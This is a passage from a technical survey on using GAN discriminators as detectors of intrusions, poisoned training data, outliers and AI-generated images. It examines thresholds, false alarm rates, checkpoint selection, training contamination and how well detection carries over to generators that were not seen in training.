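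*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) allows each bad input to come from a different, arbitrary distribution. This is useful against attackers, who won't keep to one. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, so an attacker who finds bad inputs with high scores can reduce the detection rate to zero without violating it.

### Tuning on attacks

A defender who has examples of attacks can choose the threshold that best separates them from clean inputs. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) tried 99 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 on a validation set of human-made and AI-made images. For each model, it kept the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images accepted. It fixed that threshold before running any tests, including those on unfamiliar generators.

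Choosing the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy on a validation set containing attacks is a sound procedure, but the result depends on which attacks are in the set. It also gives up one of the main advantages of a retained discriminator, that it can be set up without any attacks. Balanced accuracy gives the same weight to a 1-point rise in the false alarm rate as to a 1-point fall in the detection rate, which would be a strange choice when nearly all inputs are clean.

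Tuning on the test set is a mistake that *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists among ten common pitfalls. Their review of 30 papers from leading security conferences found at least three of the ten in every paper. A threshold is a single number, so it can't fit much random noise in a large test set. Reported accuracy is probably inflated mostly because the threshold is chosen knowing the test attacks' scores, which a defender facing a new attack would not know. *Anomaly Detection* reports that when researchers compute the threshold on the test set, F1 rises even faster with the share of anomalies.

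### GIDS

*GIDS* (Seo, Song and Kim, 2019) presents an intrusion detector for the CAN bus, the network that connects the electronic control units in a car. Any device on the bus can send messages without proving its identity, so an attacker who gets access can inject false ones. GIDS uses only each message's identifier, a three-digit hexadecimal code. It turns each digit into a row of 15 zeros and a single 1, and groups 64 consecutive messages into one small black-and-white image.

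Each image can pass through two discriminators. The first is an ordinary classifier trained on normal traffic and known attacks. If it gives the image a low score, GIDS reports an intrusion. Otherwise the image goes to the second, a GAN discriminator kept after training on normal traffic and a generator's imitations. This second discriminator is meant to catch unknown attacks.

The researchers recorded traffic from a Hyundai Sonata while injecting four kinds of message. The denial-of-service (DoS) attack sent a top-priority message every 0.3 milliseconds, the "fuzzy" attack sent random identifiers and data every 0.5 milliseconds, and the other two sent engine speed (RPM) or gear messages every millisecond. An image counted as an attack if it contained at least one injected message.

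The known-attack discriminator caught almost nothing that it had not trained on:

| Result | Trained on DoS | Trained on fuzzy | Trained on RPM | Trained on gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS images caught | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fuzzy images caught | 0.0% | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| RPM images caught | 0.0% | 33.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Gear images caught | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Normal images accepted | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

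The GAN discriminator trained on none of the four attacks and caught nearly all of them. The last column below is not in the paper but follows from the other figures:

| Attack | Detection rate | Precision | Accuracy | AUROC | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 99.6% | 96.8% | 97.9% | 0.999 | 4.3% |
| Fuzzy | 99.5% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 0.999 | 4.4% |
| RPM | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 0.999 | 4.8% |
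| Gear | 96.5% | 98.1% | 96.2% | 0.996 | 4.5% |

For every 1,000 DoS attack images, the detector catches 996 and misses 4. At 96.8% precision, those 996 are 96.8% of all alarms, so there are about 33 false alarms and 37 errors in total. At 97.9% accuracy, errors are 2.1% of all images, so there are about 1,758 images, of which 758 are normal. The DoS false alarm rate is therefore 33 out of 758, or 4.3%.

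Rounding in the published figures could shift each of these estimates by about a percentage point. A serious error is unlikely, though, because every row gives about 560 false alarms on roughly 12,000 to 13,000 normal images when scaled up to the number of attack images in the paper.

The reported accuracy averages 98% despite a false alarm rate of 4 to 5%, partly because attack images made up most of each test set, from about 57% for DoS to 74% for RPM. If only one image in a thousand contained an attack, the DoS detector's accuracy would fall only to about 96%, but its precision would fall from 96.8% to about 2%.

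A car produces about 1,954 CAN messages per second, or 30.5 images of 64 messages. A false alarm rate of 4.3 to 4.8% therefore means about 1.3 to 1.5 false alarms per second, or around 5,000 an hour. This assumes that the images don't overlap, that every rejected image raises its own alarm, and that the test's normal images resemble ordinary driving. The known-attack discriminator can't reduce the number of false alarms, because an image must pass both discriminators to be accepted. Seo and colleagues warn that any false positive can seriously affect the driver's safety. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) adds that excessive false alarms can trigger unnecessary countermeasures and erode trust, and that an attacker may cause them deliberately by slightly altering harmless traffic.

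The threshold seems to be a large part of the problem. GIDS uses 0.1, which the researchers chose by experiment. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, so they may have chosen the threshold using test data. Some normal images scored below 0.1, which they attributed to sampling error.

A lower threshold would probably have worked better. An AUROC of 0.999 leaves an area of only about 0.001 above the ROC curve, so even allowing for rounding, the detector must catch at least 85% of the DoS, fuzzy and RPM images at a 1% false alarm rate. The system could also wait for three rejected images in a row, which takes about a tenth of a second. If false alarms were independent, this would cut them to about ten an hour, but those on consecutive images from the same car probably aren't, so the improvement would be smaller.

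### A threshold at the mean clean score

Smutny (2025) used GAN discriminators to screen training data for poisoning, in which an attacker plants altered or mislabelled images in the dataset. The study trained ten GANs, one for each MNIST digit, on 1,000 images each. The discriminators had an unbounded output because, with a standard output, most images scored about 0.99 whether or not their labels were correct.

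For perturbed images, the threshold was the mean score of a separate set of clean images of the same digit. Each test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 perturbed images. Every discriminator detected all the perturbed images once ε reached about 0.2 or 0.3. With the threshold at zero instead, the discriminators detected few or no perturbed images until ε reached about 0.1.

If clean scores are symmetric around their mean, a threshold at the mean produces false positives on half of all clean images. Smutny reports a consistent number of false positives at every ε, as expected from a fixed threshold on clean images. The 50% figure is an inference from the threshold rule, and skewed scores would change it. For example, a few very low scores would lower the mean, and fewer than half of the clean images would fall below it.

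At a 50% false alarm rate, a detector that catches every perturbed image has 75% accuracy and 67% precision on this test set. Rejecting half of the images at random would catch about 50% of the perturbed ones, so 50% is the right baseline for the 100% detection rate.

Smutny argues that false alarms do little harm here, since they only mean that someone reviews or discards more images. That is reasonable for a dataset collected from the internet, where clean images are plentiful, but not for a detector in front of a working classifier, because it would turn away half of the legitimate users.

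The discriminators were less reliable on mislabelled digits. The discriminator for the digit 4 gave higher scores to 1s and 9s than to 4s, so no threshold could have filtered out the 1s and 9s while keeping the 4s. Smutny recommends the method only as a first layer alongside other defences.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and one input in a thousand is bad. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are bad and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are correct, although its accuracy is 95%.

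Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detectors because intrusions are rare. Beznosov's lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection* (2012), reproduce Axelsson's example of a computer system that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 records in a million come from intrusions. Even if a detector catches all 20, its false alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct. The detection rate matters much less in this example, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at the lower false alarm rate reduces the share of correct alarms only from 66% to about 58%.

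In the one-in-a-thousand example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. An ROC curve can look excellent even when precision is too low for many security uses, as Arp and colleagues show with an artificial example that has one attack for every hundred normal inputs.

How much low precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person investigates each one, they will probably learn to ignore a detector with a precision of 2%. If the system asks for another photograph instead, the defender may care more about the 5% of honest users who have to try again.

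### How the threshold changes a ranking

In *Diff-DDoS*, Hussain, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training a detector for attacks that flood a mobile phone network with traffic. The detector, which is not a GAN discriminator, gives each of 81 areas of Milan a probability of being under attack and flags any area whose probability is above a threshold. Their method, adversarial diffusion training, repeatedly generates realistic attacks that are hard for the detector to identify and adds them to its training data. They also tried training on attacks made with PGD, FGSM or CTGAN, a GAN for tabular data.

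At a threshold of 0.5, PGD training detected floods of text messages with an F1 of 66.8%, compared with 7.2% for the paper's own method. With a separate threshold for each method, chosen on validation attacks, the paper's method, PGD and FGSM all reached 100%, while CTGAN reached 47.3%.

These two comparisons used different test images, so the threshold may not explain the whole change. One of their detectors gives a cleaner comparison because it was tested at both thresholds on the same images. Its F1 was 4.82% at a threshold of 0.5 and 99.55% at 0.05. Its AUROC was 1.0, so it ranked the attacked areas above the others but gave most of them scores below 0.5. The validation and test attacks came from the same generator, so a threshold of 0.05 might work less well against a different kind of flood.

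Calibration also reversed a ranking in experiments by Yang and colleagues. On GenImage, a benchmark with fakes from eight generators, the detector Effort was 91.4% accurate at the default threshold, and another detector, RINE, was 81.8% accurate. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds using 100 labelled images from the test data, RINE reached 97.9% and Effort 96.6%. A defender could do the same only with a sample of the fakes that the detector would receive.

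Yang and colleagues also have a version that needs no labels and raised RINE to 97.6%. Its basic form sets the threshold at the mean score of a mixture of real and fake images, which suits a benchmark in which half the images are fake. If only one in a thousand were fake, the threshold would be close to the mean clean score, as in Smutny's study, and the detector would reject about half of all real images.

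Gushchin and colleagues show how much a fixed threshold can distort a comparison of detectors. They trained 14 detectors on the same data and applied a threshold of 0.5 to all of them. On the hardest images, false alarm rates ranged from under 1% to 59%, and the correlation between the F1 and AUROC rankings was only 0.35. One detector, LASTED, had an AUROC of 0.81 but caught just 12% of the fakes, because it scored almost every image, real or fake, on the "real" side of 0.5.

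F1 is also a poor way to rank the detectors. DMID had the best AUROC, at 0.92, but came fifth on F1 with 0.63. The detector with the 59% false alarm rate came second with 0.68. Real and fake images were weighted equally, so a detector that flagged every image would have an F1 of 0.67, higher than DMID's.

### What an accuracy claim needs to state

A defender can only use a reported accuracy if it comes with some further information:

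- The false alarm rate on clean inputs that the discriminator did not train on, with the number of inputs, and the detection rate at the same threshold.
- How the researchers chose the threshold and on which data, including whether they used any of the attacks that they later tested.
- The share of bad inputs in the test set. With the two rates above, this lets a defender recalculate accuracy and precision for the share expected in practice.
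- Which generators or attacks produced the bad inputs, with the perturbation budget and its norm where there is one.
- What the attacker knew, since a white-box attacker may reduce the detection rate drastically without changing the false alarm rate.
- The system defeat rate, if the claim is about the detector and classifier together.

In the GIDS test on DoS attacks, the GAN discriminator rejected 99.6% of images containing injected messages and about 4.3% of normal ones, using a threshold of 0.1 chosen by experiment. The traffic came from one car, and the attack made no attempt to evade the discriminator.

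## Training and selecting a discriminator for detection

A discriminator changes throughout GAN training, so a defender must choose which checkpoint to keep. The generator changes too, so each checkpoint has been trained to distinguish real data from a different set of imitations. The defender can also alter the training itself, for example by adding real outliers or stopping the generator from imitating the data too well.

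### Choosing a checkpoint

Detection performance can vary a lot from one checkpoint to the next. In *Old is Gold*, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a GAN-based detector on UCSD Ped2, a set of surveillance videos in which pedestrians are normal and bicycles, skateboards and vehicles are anomalies. The detector's AUROC sometimes changed substantially between consecutive epochs (passes through the training data). They argue that the generator is undertrained if training stops too early, and that the discriminator has trouble telling realistic fakes from real data if training stops too late.

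Kong and Ramanan found that neither the last discriminator checkpoint nor the one with the lowest training error worked for OpenGAN, their detector of images from unfamiliar classes. They attribute this to unstable training and to the tendency of GAN training to move towards equilibrium.

Generated images alone were not enough to choose a discriminator checkpoint. Kong and Ramanan tested the checkpoints from 50 epochs on two tasks, separating real images from generated ones and separating familiar classes from unfamiliar ones. The first task was much easier, and performance on it did not correlate with performance on the second. A checkpoint can reject nearly all of its own generator's images and still accept real outliers, because the generated images cover only some of the ways an input can differ from the training data.

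Some recent projects still judge training by the relative strength of the generator and discriminator. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) reports that a GAN discriminator was the hardest of its detectors to tune, and that the researchers chose its settings mostly by monitoring this balance. *Evaluating GAN-LSTM for Smart Meter Anomaly Detection in Power Systems* (2026) treats a discriminator accuracy of 50% to 90% as one sign of stable training. These checks can catch a failed training run, but the OpenGAN results suggest that they reveal little about how well a discriminator detects real outliers.

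Kong and Ramanan succeeded by keeping the discriminator checkpoint that best separated normal images from real outliers in a validation set.

### OpenGAN

The full version of OpenGAN also trains on outliers. Its objective has three terms:

$$\max_D \min_G \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\left[\log D(x)\right]}_{\text{familiar classes}} + \lambda_o \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\log(1-D(x))\right]}_{\text{real outliers}} + \lambda_G \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log(1-D(G(z)))\right]}_{\text{generated}}$$

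The first and third terms are those of an ordinary GAN, with normal examples as the real data. The second is new and rewards the discriminator for giving real outliers low scores. The weights $\lambda_o$ and $\lambda_G$ set how much the outliers and the generated examples count.

Maximising the objective separately at each input, as for an ordinary GAN, gives the ideal score:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{normal}}(x)}{p_{\text{normal}}(x) + \lambda_o\, p_{\text{outlier}}(x) + \lambda_G\, p_g(x)}$$

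When training includes real outliers, the discriminator compares normal data with both those outliers and the generator's output. Even if the generator matched the normal data perfectly, the score could still separate normal data from outliers like those in training. The score would remain undefined wherever the densities of normal data, generated data and training outliers are all zero.

Setting $\lambda_o$ to zero leaves an ordinary GAN, which Kong and Ramanan call OpenGAN-0 when they select its checkpoint with real outliers. They built each version in a pixel form and a feature form. The pixel form uses convolutional networks on whole images. The feature form takes the 512 numbers that a trained classifier computes just before its final layer, and its generator produces fake sets of these numbers. The feature discriminator is a fully connected network of about 2 MB, compared with about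 11 MB for the pixel discriminator.

In the first experiment, six of the ten classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) were normal and the other four were outliers. For Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes were normal and 180 were outliers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five random splits, with a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures distance to the training examples, for comparison:

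| Dataset | Nearest neighbour, pixels | Nearest neighbour, features | OpenGAN-0, pixels | OpenGAN-0, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.931 | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.534 | 0.888 | 0.881 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.544 | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.528 | 0.692 | 0.795 | 0.907 |

Classifier features helped the discriminator considerably on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. They also helped the nearest-neighbour detector on every dataset, so part of the gain comes from the classifier rather than from GAN training.

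These AUROCs are probably optimistic, because Kong and Ramanan measured them on the same validation images that they used to choose the checkpoint. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images, lists Kong and Ramanan's paper among several that tuned detectors on test samples. The benchmark instead selects checkpoints using outliers whose classes do not appear among the test outliers. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) still uses this benchmark to compare methods, including OpenGAN.

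Kong and Ramanan's second experiment is a fairer test. All 200 Tiny ImageNet classes were normal, and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST or Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They used one outlier dataset for training or checkpoint selection and tested on each of the four. Leaving out the cases where both datasets were the same gives these results over the remaining 12 pairs:

| Detector | Use of real outliers | Mean AUROC | Worst AUROC |
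|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, pixels | Training | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Plain classifier, features | Training | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| OpenGAN-0, pixels | Selection only | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| OpenGAN-0, features | Selection only | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| OpenGAN, pixels | Training | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| OpenGAN, features | Training | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The plain classifiers learned to separate normal images from one set of outliers, without a generator. Those trained on pixels did no better than guessing, on average, when tested on different outliers. Adding generated examples clearly helped, and the feature version of OpenGAN-0 did about as well on average as the version that trained on outliers. The pixel version of OpenGAN-0 was riskier, with an AUROC of only 0.55 on MNIST after selection on CIFAR-10.

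OpenGAN-0 did much worse at finding unfamiliar objects within Cityscapes images, pixel by pixel. The feature version had an AUROC of 0.709 and the pixel version 0.549, while using the segmentation network's highest class probability gave 0.721. Training on outlier pixels as well raised the feature version to 0.885, so selecting a discriminator was not enough on its own here.

All of these outliers were real images with unfamiliar content, which should be easy to recognise from classifier features. Those features might help less against generated inputs. A classifier is not trained to preserve small traces of how an image was made, so a synthetic face may have the same features as a real one. Kong and Ramanan leave tests on perturbed inputs to future work.

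### The claim to need only normal data

A retained discriminator is appealing partly because it trains without examples of attacks, but it still needs some real outliers for model selection. OpenGAN-0 fits its weights using only normal data and generated examples, and the defender then uses real outliers to choose which of about 50 checkpoints to deploy. That choice takes fewer than six bits of information, so the outliers contribute very little information directly, but it still matters because the checkpoints differ so much.

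The second experiment suggests that the validation outliers need not be the ones the detector will eventually face. A defender could probably use a public dataset to stand in for unfamiliar images. For perturbed inputs, the obvious substitute is a set of known attacks, but the detector might then miss new ones, as discussed earlier. Kong and Ramanan warn that a validation set with an unknown bias could "catastrophically hurt" detection.

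Recent papers differ in how strongly they state what a discriminator learns. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) says that a discriminator trained on normal operation approximates the support of the normal data (the region those data occupy). This claim is stronger than the theory supports, because the discriminator's score also depends on the generator. *Quantum enhanced ensemble GANs for anomaly detection in continuous biomanufacturing* (2025) more carefully says that a single discriminator learns the boundary between normal data and one generator's output, and it combines several discriminators for that reason.

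The defender may also use real attacks to set the threshold. *SAGEGAN* (2026), a malware detector, scores an input by adding its reconstruction error to the negative of its discriminator logit. *SAGEGAN* chose the threshold on a validation set that contained real malware, then kept it fixed for all later tests. Its balanced accuracy therefore depends partly on known malware.

### Holding the generator back

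If a perfect generator makes the discriminator useless, one remedy is to train the generator towards something other than a perfect match. Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019), in *Fence GAN*, push generated examples to the edge of the normal data. Their generator minimises

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left|\alpha - D(G(z_i))\right|}_{\text{encirclement}} + \beta \, \underbrace{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\|G(z_i)-\mu\right\|_2\right)^{-1}}_{\text{dispersion}}$$

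where μ is the average of the generated examples. The encirclement term is lowest when they all score α, a value between 0 and 1 that stands for the edge of the data. Examples that score higher count as too far inside the data, and those that score lower as too far outside. The dispersion term falls as the examples spread out, which discourages them from gathering at one point on the edge.

Ngo and colleagues also multiply the generated term in the discriminator's loss by γ, a number no greater than 1, so that the discriminator makes fewer mistakes on real data. This changes the ideal score to $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}} + \gamma p_g)$ and adds $\log(1/\gamma)$ to every logit, or about 2.3 for γ = 0.1. For a fixed generator, the ideal ranking of inputs stays the same, so any improvement in AUROC must come from how γ changes training.

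Ngo and colleagues tested Fence GAN on CIFAR-10 with each class in turn as the anomaly. Its discriminator reached an AUROC of at least 0.60 every time and beat the comparison methods on nine of the ten classes. An AUROC of 0.60 is better than guessing but weak for a defence. When ships were the anomaly, their average score was 0.521, while airplanes, a normal class, averaged 0.505. The scores of generated images also spread across the whole range instead of settling at the intended 0.5. Ngo and colleagues tuned α and γ for each dataset and describe only training and test sets, so they may have used test anomalies to choose the settings.

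Adiban, Safari and Salvi (2020), in *STEP-GAN*, use several generators against one discriminator. A single generator can suffer from mode collapse, where it imitates only some kinds of real example. STEP-GAN's discriminator has to identify which of the $n$ generators produced each fake, which pushes the generators towards different parts of the data. A further output gives the probability that the input is real, and its ideal value is

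$$D^*_{\text{real}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{g_i}(x)}$$

Adding generators gives the discriminator more to compare with the real data, but doesn't by itself prevent an equilibrium. If ten generators all matched the data, the discriminator would give every input a score of 1/11. STEP-GAN prevents this by pausing the generators whenever the discriminator accepts too few real examples or rejects too few generated ones. A minimum of 90% for both rates worked best, which keeps the discriminator much further ahead of the generators than the 50% to 90% accuracy in the smart-meter study.

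The 2020 paper reports 100% accuracy in detecting power-grid attacks when the GAN has five or more generators, but it has no separate validation set for choosing the settings. *A step-by-step training method for multi generator GANs* (Adiban, Siniscalchi and Salvi, 2023) added one. Test accuracy on the power-grid data rose from 65.7% with one generator to 99.5% with ten, then fell to 97.4% with twenty. About 71% of the records were attacks, so if the test set had the same mix, labelling every record an attack would be more accurate than using the GAN with one generator.

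The pausing limits mattered just as much. With ten generators, lowering both from 90% to 60% cut validation accuracy from 98.6% to 75.0%. The validation data included attacks, so choosing STEP-GAN's settings also relied on real outliers. Adiban and colleagues then used the same settings on seven other datasets, where AUROC averaged 0.871 and ranged from 0.777 to 0.981. These results are probably a better guide to what a defender could expect without attacks to tune on.

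Zaheer and colleagues use an early version of the generator as a source of bad examples. Their generator is a network that reconstructs its input, and they save a copy after the first epoch, when its reconstructions are still poor. After 20 to 30 epochs of normal training, they freeze the generator and train only the discriminator for 75 more steps. It learns to accept real images and the current generator's reconstructions, and to reject two kinds of bad example:

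- Reconstructions from the early generator.
- "Pseudo-anomalies", which they make by averaging two early reconstructions and passing the result through the current generator.

At test time, the current generator reconstructs the input and the discriminator scores the reconstruction. On Ped2, the extra training raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.981. The AUROC was 0.951 without pseudo-anomalies and 0.959 without the early reconstructions. Skipping the final pass through the current generator lowered it to 0.885, which is worse than with no extra training. The bad examples apparently have to resemble what the discriminator receives when the input is a real anomaly.

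The extra training also made the choice of checkpoint much less important, since results were similar whichever epoch it started from. This helps a defender who has few outliers. But the discriminator no longer separates real from generated images, because its training labels the current generator's reconstructions as good. It might therefore detect generated inputs poorly, even though it detects unusual events well.

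### Contaminated training data

All of these methods assume that the "normal" training data contain no anomalies. Berg, Felsberg and Ahlberg argued in *Unsupervised Adversarial Learning of Anomaly Detection in the Wild* (2020) that meeting this assumption already requires a form of labelling, because someone has to remove the anomalies.

Suppose a fraction $c$ of the training data consists of attacks with density $p_a$. At an attack input that normal data would never produce, the ideal score of an ordinary discriminator becomes

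$$D^*(x) = \frac{c\,p_a(x)}{c\,p_a(x) + p_g(x)}$$

With 2% contamination, this score is above 1/2 wherever the generator's density is less than 2% of the attack density. A small number of attacks can therefore receive high scores if the generator rarely produces similar inputs.

Berg and colleagues measured the effect of 2% contamination on two GAN-based detectors. Their own method trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector the generator can take as input. It scores the image mostly by the length of that vector, which tends to be shorter for anomalies, and gives a small weight to the generator's reconstruction error. With cars from CIFAR-10 as the normal class, contamination lowered the method's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.64. On microscope images of cells, the AUROC fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. An earlier method, f-AnoGAN, fell from 0.45 to 0.44 on the cars, but it was no better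 than guessing even without contamination. Berg and colleagues' method discards the discriminator after training, so these results are only indirect evidence about a discriminator kept for detection.

*Unsupervised Event Outlier Detection in Continuous Time* (2024) tested a GAN-based detector of unusual event sequences with much heavier contamination in the training data. The detector still performed well when only 60% of the training sequences were clean. With no clean sequences, its AUROC was about 0.5, as expected when the discriminator learns to treat corrupted sequences as real.

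Contaminated training data also weakens other kinds of detector. In *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024), one energy-based detector's F1 fell from 93% to 78% on a standard set of network traffic. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) contaminated the training data of 11 detectors for a water treatment plant, none of them a GAN, at rates of 1% to 10%. Adding attack records did far more damage than adding noise to normal ones, and a detector's performance after clean training did not predict its performance after contaminated training. If the same is true of GAN discriminators, a defender who collects training data from an open source, where an attacker could plant examples, cannot rely on a high AUROC after clean training.

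## Detecting generated inputs

A discriminator kept as a detector has trained against only one generator, but the fakes it has to detect may also come from other GANs or other kinds of models. Many fakes now come from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps to produce an image. Detectors trained on one GAN's images usually do well on images from that GAN, worse on those from other GANs, and often little better than guessing on those from diffusion models.

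### Why detection falls off

The ideal discriminator's logit is the log of the ratio between the real density and its own generator's density. Suppose the fakes come from another source, with density $h$. Their average logit is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim h}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, p_g) - \mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average is negative, meaning that the fakes look generated, only if the new source is closer to the discriminator's own generator than to the real data. For the discriminator's own generator the first term is zero, so the average can't be positive. A good new generator is close to the real data, and if it makes different mistakes from the old one, its fakes will probably look real on average.

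The earlier example had real data from N(0,1), a generator producing N(1,1), and a threshold of 0.24 that rejected 4.9% of real inputs. Now give each input a second, independent feature, also N(0,1) in the real data, which the generator reproduces perfectly. The ideal discriminator ignores this feature because it never helps to tell the two apart. Here is how it does on fakes from four sources:

| Source of the fakes | Error in first feature | Error in second feature | AUROC | Detection rate |
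|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own generator | +1 | 0 | 0.76 | 26% |
| A generator with a similar but smaller error | +0.5 | 0 | 0.64 | 12% |
| A generator with an unrelated error | 0 | +1 | 0.50 | 4.9% |
| A generator with the opposite error | −1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.4% |

The unrelated error is as large as the original one, but the discriminator rejects fakes with that error no more often than real inputs. It scores fakes with the opposite error as more real than real data.

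GANs tend to share some errors. *A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* (Passos, Jodas and colleagues, 2022) describes work that traced strong artefacts in the frequency spectrum of GAN images to upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small grid of numbers into a full image. A discriminator that has learned to spot these artefacts in one GAN's output might recognise them in another's, but images from a diffusion model may not contain them.

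### One generator's traces

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, examined an existing detector that had trained on 360,000 real photographs and 360,000 fakes from ProGAN, an image GAN. It is an ordinary classifier and not a retained discriminator, but it learns from the same kind of signal, real images against one generator's fakes. It was about 100% accurate on ProGAN itself. On other sources, it did as follows:

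| Source of the fakes | Kind of model | Real images accepted | Fakes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | GAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion | Diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion | Diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E mini | Autoregressive (builds an image piece by piece) | 99.6% | 4.9% |

The detector averaged 51% accuracy on latent diffusion because it classified nearly every image as real, rather than guessing at random. Ojha and colleagues argue that it had learned to detect ProGAN's traces and treated the real class as a "sink" for any image without them. When they plotted the detector's internal features, the ProGAN fakes formed one tight cluster, while the diffusion fakes were mixed in with real photographs. Images from two of the GANs also had a repeated pattern in their frequency spectra that the diffusion images lacked.

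A badly placed threshold explains only part of the failure. Tuning the threshold on each test set, which gives the detector an unfair advantage, raised its accuracy on latent diffusion from 51% to 63% and its average accuracy over all 19 test sets from 65% to 76%.

"Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models" uses features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions on 400 million pairs, and never to separate real images from fake ones. CLIP's weights stay frozen, and it converts each image into a list of 768 numbers. One version of the detector finds the most similar images in a bank of real photographs and ProGAN fakes, and gives the new image their label. Another trains a single linear layer on the 768 numbers. On images from diffusion and autoregressive models not seen in training, these detectors were about 82–84% accurate, compared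 with 53–58% for detectors whose entire network was trained to separate real from fake.

Freezing the network seems to be essential. When the researchers trained all of CLIP on the same ProGAN data, it averaged 61% over the 19 test sets, slightly worse than the original detector. The choice of network matters too, since features from networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs did much worse than CLIP's.

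Detectors of diffusion images can also do poorly on GAN images. After training on latent diffusion fakes, the ordinary detector had an average precision of only 60% on GAN images, while a linear layer on frozen CLIP features reached 97%. (Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate.) *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that two detectors of diffusion images, LaRE² and AEROBLADE, failed on fakes from three GANs, although its own method did better.

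This weakens the case for using a discriminator's hidden features instead of its score. The discriminator learns those features by training to tell real inputs from fake ones, so they may have the same bias towards one generator's traces.

### Retained discriminators on unfamiliar fakes

In *Deepfake Detection using GAN Discriminators* (2021), Aduwala, Arigala and colleagues tested retained discriminators on deepfake videos, in which one person's features replace another's. They trained the discriminator alone, then together with a generator, and then extracted it as a detector. They tried several architectures and datasets, combined discriminators into ensembles, and used MesoNet, a small network designed to detect deepfakes, as a baseline.

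Neither the single discriminators nor the ensembles did well on videos from unknown sources. Combining discriminators helps if their generators make different mistakes and the new fakes contain at least one of those mistakes. In the two-feature example, an ensemble of discriminators that all ignore the second feature would still miss every error in it. Deepfakes also often differ in kind from GAN output, since some face-swapping tools use autoencoders or conventional computer graphics.

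Other deepfake detectors have the same weakness, so GAN training may not be the main cause. *How Generalizable are Deepfake Image Detectors?* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested five detection methods on six datasets and found that none generalised to a new dataset without some examples from it. The detectors had learned properties specific to the method that made the fakes. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) got better results on 14 video datasets by adapting large pretrained image networks, and found it essential to pair each fake in the training set with the real video it came from. Pairing stops a detector from relying on differences in subject or setting. A GAN's discriminator usually lacks this safeguard because the GAN's imitations have no real counterparts.

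Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, are more optimistic about reusing discriminators. They took the discriminator from a ProGAN trained on celebrity faces at 64-by-64 resolution and tested it on nine other sources of fakes, including GANs, face-editing tools and DALL-E 3. They then fine-tuned it on 15,000 other real faces and 15,000 from a diffusion model. The table gives the average accuracy over the nine sources, using three different sets of real photographs:

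| Real photographs | Retained discriminator | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 68.7% | 45.1% |
| IMDB-WIKI | 68.3% | 66.0% |
| "Real Person" | 52.7% | 39.7% |

An accuracy of 68% is better than guessing, and slightly better than the best of six published detectors on the first two sets. But changing only the real photographs lowered accuracy to 53%, while one of the published detectors reached 78% on the same set. Fine-tuning on diffusion fakes lowered accuracy on all three sets. The paper's headline result, an F1 of 74%, comes from the fine-tuned version on IMDB-WIKI, where F1 rose even though accuracy fell.

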